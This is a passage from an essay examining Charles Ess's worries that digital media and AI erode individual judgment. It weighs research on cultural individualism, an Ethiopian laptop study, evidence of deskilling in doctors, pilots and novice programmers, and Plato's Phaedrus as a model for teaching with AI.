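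Economic development, especially white-collar work, education and income, was the strongest predictor of the rise in individualism. Development tended to increase first, and individualism followed over the next decade (WBGO, 2018). In an earlier study of the United States, Grossmann and Varnum found that social class was the only factor that consistently changed before individualism did (Association for Psychological Science, *Increasing Individualism in US Linked with Rise of White-Collar Jobs*). An office worker with her own salary can afford to live alone and is freer to disagree with her parents, regardless of the media she uses.

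Newer work covers the smartphone years and shows a less uniform pattern. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analysed surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries from 1981 to 2022. Support for personal freedom over obedience to the group grew in Europe, Oceania and the Americas, but stayed about the same in Asia and Africa. Between the first survey and the last, the share of people who thought children should learn obedience fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia but rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan. Wealth doesn't fully explain these differences. Income per head roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020, but acceptance of homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong.

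These results don't fit Ess's fears very well. Western countries took up digital media early and heavily, and their citizens became more tolerant of divorce and less keen on obedience. *Cultural values and digital gap* (2024) reports that countries with more internet and social media users tend to have different cultural values, and interprets this as a shift towards self-expression. But this only compares countries, and the richer ones have both more internet use and more self-expression. Jackson and Medvedev reviewed earlier research and found little evidence that foreign films and television persuade people to adopt foreign values.

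The answer also depends on what researchers measure. Values in China became less individualist in the survey data of Santos and colleagues, but *Chinese culture became more individualistic* (2023) reaches the opposite conclusion using data on family structure between 1953 and 2017. In Japan, divorce and living alone have increased since the mid-twentieth century, but *Temporal Changes in Individualism and Their Ramification in Japan* (2017) describes persisting collectivism that conflicts with these changes. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* (2014) cites a comparison in which some indicators moved towards individualism and others towards collectivism in both Japan and the United States. The word "we" became rarer in American books from the 1960s to the 1980s and has become more common since.

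Ess could use these mixed results in his defence, because the usual measures may miss the self he has in mind. In a census, a widow who lives alone counts as an individualist even if she exchanges messages with her sisters all day. A young man who cares more about his friends than his parents also counts as one on the usual measures, although his friendships may be the most important thing about him. Kulisch, Domínguez Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents*, also warn that independent and interdependent ways of seeing oneself can exist side by side in one culture. National averages hide such mixtures, and Ess relies on similar generalisations. Marco Tiozzo and Torbjörn Ott (2021), in a Swedish review of Ess's *Digital Media Ethics*, objected that he reasons as if everyone in a culture shared its values, though he calls such generalisations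 mere aids to thinking.

National trends can count against the idea that media have pulled whole populations strongly away from individualism, but they can't rule out an effect, since individualism might have grown even faster without television and phones. To test this, researchers would need to compare places that had similar wealth and schooling but got connected at different times, and ask people how they understood themselves before and after.

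### Laptops in Ethiopia

Hansen, Postmes and colleagues (2014), in *How Modernization Instigates Social Change*, came closer to such a test. In 2008 a charity gave laptops to thousands of Ethiopian children. The researchers questioned 573 children at three schools that received laptops and 485 at three similar schools that didn't, shortly before the laptops arrived and again six months later. The children were about twelve or thirteen and rated the importance of various values from 1 to 5. The changes were largest in the countryside.

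| Rural children's average rating | Laptop: before | Laptop: after | No laptop: before | No laptop: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 2.85 | 3.46 | 3.55 | 3.69 |
| Helping others | 2.98 | 3.69 | 3.61 | 3.67 |
| Conformity | 3.21 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.07 |
| Tradition | 3.08 | 3.72 | 3.48 | 3.61 |
| Treating boys and girls equally | 2.98 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.66 |

The children with laptops came to care more about making their own decisions and about equality between boys and girls, but also about obeying their parents and their religion. Hansen and colleagues had not expected traditional values to rise, and suggest that the children were protecting their place in the family as they became more independent. In an earlier experiment, Hansen's team found that children who used their laptops came to see themselves as more independent, though their sense of connection to others hardly declined.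 Children whose laptops had broken changed much less.

Some of the rise might have happened without the laptops. The rural children who had them started well below the others on every value and had mostly caught up six months later. Ratings of everything also went up, which may mean the children simply became more enthusiastic about the questionnaire. City children started closer together, and their ratings also rose more with a laptop than without one, but by smaller amounts.

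The laptops also had no internet connection. The children used them mostly during school breaks, away from their teachers and parents, and 39 per cent named writing as their favourite use, more than any other activity. Only about 4 per cent chose the chat program, which worked only within a few metres of another laptop. So the experiment can't show what social media do to children, but it does suggest that a digital device can encourage independence when children use it to write, one of the skills Ess hopes to preserve.

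## Education in judgment and Ess's warning about AI

An Ethiopian child who wrote a story on her laptop in 2008 had to find the words herself, while a student with ChatGPT can get a story by asking for one. This difference matters more to Ess than the change from paper to screen, because he values writing for what the effort does to the writer. He explains this view in his January 2025 essay, which Elon University published with nearly 200 others in *Being Human in 2035*.

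The essay contains much of the idea of *Bildung*, though not the word. Ess wants public education to foster "human autonomy, phronetic judgment and civic virtues" ("phronetic" is the adjective from phronesis). He also calls for a "New Enlightenment" that would restore democratic norms and liberal education, revised to reflect what people have learned in the past two centuries. He fears that a rich few will use AI to develop themselves while everyone else loses both the tools and the schooling, so the state would at least have to keep such schools open to all. But he proposes no curriculum or law. He was slightly more specific in the Onlife volume, where he warned that "digital" in "digitally literate society" can mislead, since people still have bodies, and advised keeping up reading and writing alongside digital skills. "Digital Bildung" is a fair name for this proposal, though other scholars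 have done more to develop the idea under that name.

### How practice disappears

In the 2025 essay, Ess counts skills such as knitting, driving a car and diagnosing an illness among the virtues that people build through practice, along with patience, courage and moral judgment. Nobody can practise for someone else, so a machine that takes over a task also takes away a chance to learn. Ess expects this to lead to deskilling, in which people lose a capacity they had, and no-skilling, in which they never get the chance to acquire it.

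Ess's main example is judging, which for him covers sports referees and civil servants as well as judges in court. Suppose a civil servant decides claims for injuries at work. She notices that a man's account of his fall doesn't match his doctor's letter, and she has to work out whether he is lying or just writes poorly. Sometimes a tribunal overturns her decision, and she learns from it. Then her office buys a program that reads the files and recommends a decision, which she signs. After five years she has signed thousands of decisions but thought hard about very few, and she has become worse at judging claims. The young man who replaces her has never decided a claim without the program. Medical educators have a word for situations like his, "never-skilling", which is in the title of a *Nature Medicine* article that *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites.

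Ess makes the same argument about students who get ChatGPT to summarise their reading and write their essays. Finding the point of a difficult article takes interpretation, which he considers a form of judgment. He compares these students to Kierkegaard's schoolboys, who copy the answers from the back of the book and think they have cheated their master. The comparison also shows how schools differ from offices, since the injured man needs a decision and benefits from a program that decides well, while a student's essay is useful only for what the student learns by writing it.

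Ess finds no-skilling the more frightening of the two. The older civil servant may at least notice that she has lost something. Ess takes from Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* the idea that people who never learned what autonomy was will not miss it.

### Better systems and more delegation

Ess also thinks that AI systems judge badly. He mentions COMPAS, a program that American courts and parole boards have used to estimate who will reoffend, and cites the computer scientist Katharina Zweig to support the view that current systems cannot fully reproduce phronetic judgment. AI has improved a great deal since he wrote this, so anyone whose argument relies on its failures will have to keep revising it.

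But the argument about practice holds even without those failures, because the civil servant will leave more to the program the better it is. If it often gets claims wrong, she has to check its work, and checking is a kind of practice. If it makes one mistake in a thousand files, checking becomes dull, and her manager will question the hour a day she spends on it.

Engineers have long known a version of this problem as the "ironies of automation". *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews evidence that people who no longer routinely control a process may be less ready to intervene, even though they remain responsible for its rare failures. It also reports that people are especially likely to accept a machine's errors when they are not individually accountable for the result. An office could therefore make the civil servant write her own reasons for each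 decision, though this would take up some of the time the program was supposed to save.

A serious objection to keeping her in practice is that the injured man wants the right decision and has no reason to accept a worse one for the sake of her character. Ess can reply that somebody must be able to tell whether the program is fair. He can add that citizens need judgment when they vote, serve on juries or raise children, and won't have it if they never use it at work. These are good reasons for people to keep judging regularly, but they don't require a human to decide every claim. The office could have its staff decide a sample of claims without the program, much as airlines make pilots practise in simulators.

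### What the studies measured

Ess counts diagnosis among the virtues, and the best-known evidence of deskilling is close to one of his own examples. Endoscopists examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on their screens. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced endoscopists in Poland who had begun to use such a system for some of their examinations. They compared examinations done without AI before and after the system was introduced. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on AI and human judgment.

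*Brainrot* (2026) argues that people overlook deskilling as a risk of AI, and it concludes from this study that exposure to AI substantially reduced the doctors' ability. It mentions that the doctors' examinations were randomly assigned to use AI or not, but random assignment can't rule out other changes between the earlier and later periods, such as a heavier workload or patients with fewer adenomas. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also points to an earlier trial in which the same kind of AI didn't help doctors find more adenomas. If the AI helped so little, it is less clear why doctors would have come to depend on it, though they may have relaxed because they expected it to help.

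Research on pilots supports Ess better. In a 2014 study that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats as the best-established precedent, Casner and colleagues found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact, but that pilots became worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. Their minds also wandered more. If other professions resemble flying, people may lose judgment before more visible skills.

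No-skilling is harder to study because researchers would have to follow people who have had AI from the beginning, and most experiments cover a single task. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 novice software engineers a programming task and let some of them use an AI assistant. *Brainrot* reports that those with the assistant understood the concepts less well afterwards and were worse at reading code and finding errors, especially if they had used the assistant passively. They were also not significantly faster.

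*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a three-phase experiment with logic puzzles. Participants could ask a simulated assistant for help in one phase and later had to work without it. They asked more often when help cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. A statistical model that estimated each person's underlying ability suggested that initial weakness at puzzles did not explain this result. People's progress was more closely linked to how much they had reasoned for themselves while they had the assistant than to how often they had asked for help. This fits Ess's view that practice is what counts, and it means that people can use AI and still learn.

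*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* summarises an OECD synthesis that finds a similar pattern in several studies. People did better with generative AI, but the advantage disappeared when they lost access, and sometimes they did worse than people who had never had it. The same review discusses experiments in which ChatGPT improved people's scores in logical reasoning but left them overestimating how well they had done. This should be among the more worrying results for Ess, since phronesis includes correcting one's own judgment, and people can't correct mistakes they don't notice.

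Experience with older technology is more reassuring. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* sets the evidence of deskilling against a large body of contrary research on earlier tools. In 1986, for example, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart reviewed 79 studies of calculators and found that pupils who used them in ordinary mathematics lessons generally kept up their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was the fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back. Those children were still learning basic arithmetic, which suggests that a tool does more harm before a person has learned the skill than after.

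All of these studies measure skills, not virtues in the moral sense. An endoscopist who misses an adenoma may be as honest and caring as ever. Aristotle distinguished skill from practical wisdom because a skilled doctor can use her knowledge to poison somebody, while a person with practical wisdom also wants the right things. Ess defines virtue so broadly that a decline in diagnostic skill sounds like evidence about courage or care.

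Some research is more closely related to character. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* cites a 2026 conference paper with the claim that AI assistance "reduces persistence" in its title, and perseverance is on Ess's list of virtues. But giving up early on a task in an experiment is very different from giving up on a marriage or a political cause. Ess relies on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who argued in 2010 that the design of social media threatened patience, perseverance and empathy. Ess says it has become "painfully clear" that these have declined further, but he offers no measurements. Sara Konrath and colleagues, who have tracked American students' answers to an empathy questionnaire since 1979, found that scores fell until about 2009 and then recovered as smartphones spread. Students may overstate their empathy, but they presumably did so in 1979 as well, so this probably doesn't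 explain the changes.

### Plato and the classroom

Ess takes his model for teaching with AI from Plato's *Phaedrus*, which contains a famous complaint about writing as a new medium. The god Theuth offers writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus answers that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories and will seem wise without being so. Socrates adds that a written text can't answer questions or defend itself.

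Since about 2012, some scholars have cited this story as an early example of the moral panic Jarvis sees in today's fears. Ess calls that reading "deeply mistaken" in his announcement of a new article (2026), *new chapter on the Phaedrus, new media technologies, analogies for AI*. The article, "The Gardens of Letters", treats the whole dialogue as a story about growing up that ends by returning to its beginning. Phaedrus first appears carrying under his cloak a written speech he wants to memorize. He then hears Socrates make a speech, take it back and make a better one, and by the end the two agree on what writing is good for. Thamus's verdict comes before that agreement, so it is not necessarily Plato's final view.

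The article's title comes from Socrates' comparison of teaching with farming. A sensible farmer sows his serious crop in suitable soil and waits months for it to ripen. Socrates says that a wise man will plant his "gardens of letters" for amusement and as a store of reminders, and will do his serious teaching in conversation. Ess concludes that Plato wanted people to understand the strengths and limits of speech and writing, and to use them together in the search for wisdom. He calls this cultivation "kubernetic", after the Greek word for a ship's pilot, from which Wiener also took "cybernetics". A person with phronesis keeps correcting her judgment as a pilot keeps correcting a ship's course.

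Ess applies this to generative AI and to his teaching. An essay course could apply it by having students write a first draft alone, ask a chatbot for the strongest objections, and then defend a revised version aloud in front of the class. A chatbot can answer questions, so one of Socrates's complaints about books doesn't apply to it. But it can also answer for the student, who then gets no practice defending what she thinks. The logic-puzzle experiment gives some support for having students reason first, though it didn't involve writing essays.

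Thamus was largely right about memory, which is a difficulty for the model. Few people can now recite a long poem, and hardly anyone minds, because they can look it up in a book. Losing a capacity is therefore not always a disaster, and Ess has to explain why judgment is different. His best answer is probably that people need judgment to use everything else. Someone who can't judge won't know when to trust the program that judges for her. She could go by its record, as patients do with surgeons, but somebody has to be competent to keep that record.

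### Other versions of digital Bildung

Christensen (2023), in *On Digital Bildung*, starts from the premise that people and technology are already entangled. He draws on Floridi and on Katherine Hayles, an American literary scholar who studies how humans and machines think together. He also uses Theodor Adorno's critical idea of Bildung. Adorno feared that modern culture gave people a half-education, in which they consumed cultural goods without being changed by them.

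Christensen wants education to raise critical awareness of digital matters. A student might ask who trained a chatbot, what it does with her questions, and why she has begun to write like it. Ess would probably welcome such questions, but he also wants her to practise an older medium so that she has some independence from the newer one. If people are as entangled with technology as Christensen thinks, that independence can only be partial, since her handwritten essay will contain ideas and phrases she picked up online. Still, she could understand all of this without being able to write a good argument, and Ess's remedy addresses that weakness.

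The Danish scholars Jesper Tække and Michael Paulsen also connect Bildung with media. Before *A New Perspective on Education in the Digital Age*, they worked with an upper-secondary class in Denmark whose teachers used Twitter in lessons. Many teachers at the time banned or ignored social media. In the experiment, students used Twitter to discuss their work with each other and with people outside the school. Such an education teaches judgment about a medium by having students use it together, whereas Ess puts more weight on solitary reading and writing.

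Denmark also has a much older tradition of this kind. At its folk high schools, which date from the 1840s, adults live together for weeks or months and study without exams. Teachers there have long regarded communal life as part of Bildung. If living together does teach people to judge for themselves, then solitary reading is only one way to learn this, and a relational self can learn it too.

### Whose virtues?

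A school that tries to form character has to decide what kind of character it wants. Ess bases his choice on virtue ethics, which he denies is parochial. In the 2025 essay he calls it "as close to a humanly universal ethical framework as we have", arguing that people everywhere want to know how to be content and flourish. He has a point, since Aristotle and Confucius both thought that people become good through practice.

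Vallor's *Virtues in the digital age* (2023) examines a disagreement that remains despite this common ground. Liberal ideals put the individual and her rights first, while in communitarian ideals, shared practices "sustain a shared life of social harmony and unity". Vallor asks whether and how people can overcome this divide, which resembles the contrast between Ess's two selves.

Ess's list includes both patience and courage. Suppose a young wife lives with her husband's parents, and his mother criticises her every day. A teacher who values harmony may praise her for bearing it patiently, while one who values independence may urge her to have the courage to answer back. Both believe in virtue, and both can say that she should use phronesis to judge what the situation requires. But appealing to phronesis raises the same problem as relational autonomy, because her family also taught her how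 to read such situations.

Ess (2020) tries to deal with such differences through pluralism, using phronesis to seek an overlapping consensus between cultures. He hopes this can replace "computer-mediated colonization", in which technology carries its designers' values into other people's lives. The approach works when cultures apply a shared value in different ways, but less well when they disagree about whether the young wife's independence is worth a quarrel at all. In the 2025 essay Ess takes a side, since he credits the Enlightenment with showing that the virtues sustain human autonomy and wants schools to serve autonomy and democracy.

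A Confucian could reject that aim and still share Ess's worry about AI. A son who has a chatbot write to his parents every week gets little practice in filial piety, just as a student who has it write her essays gets little practice in thinking for herself.
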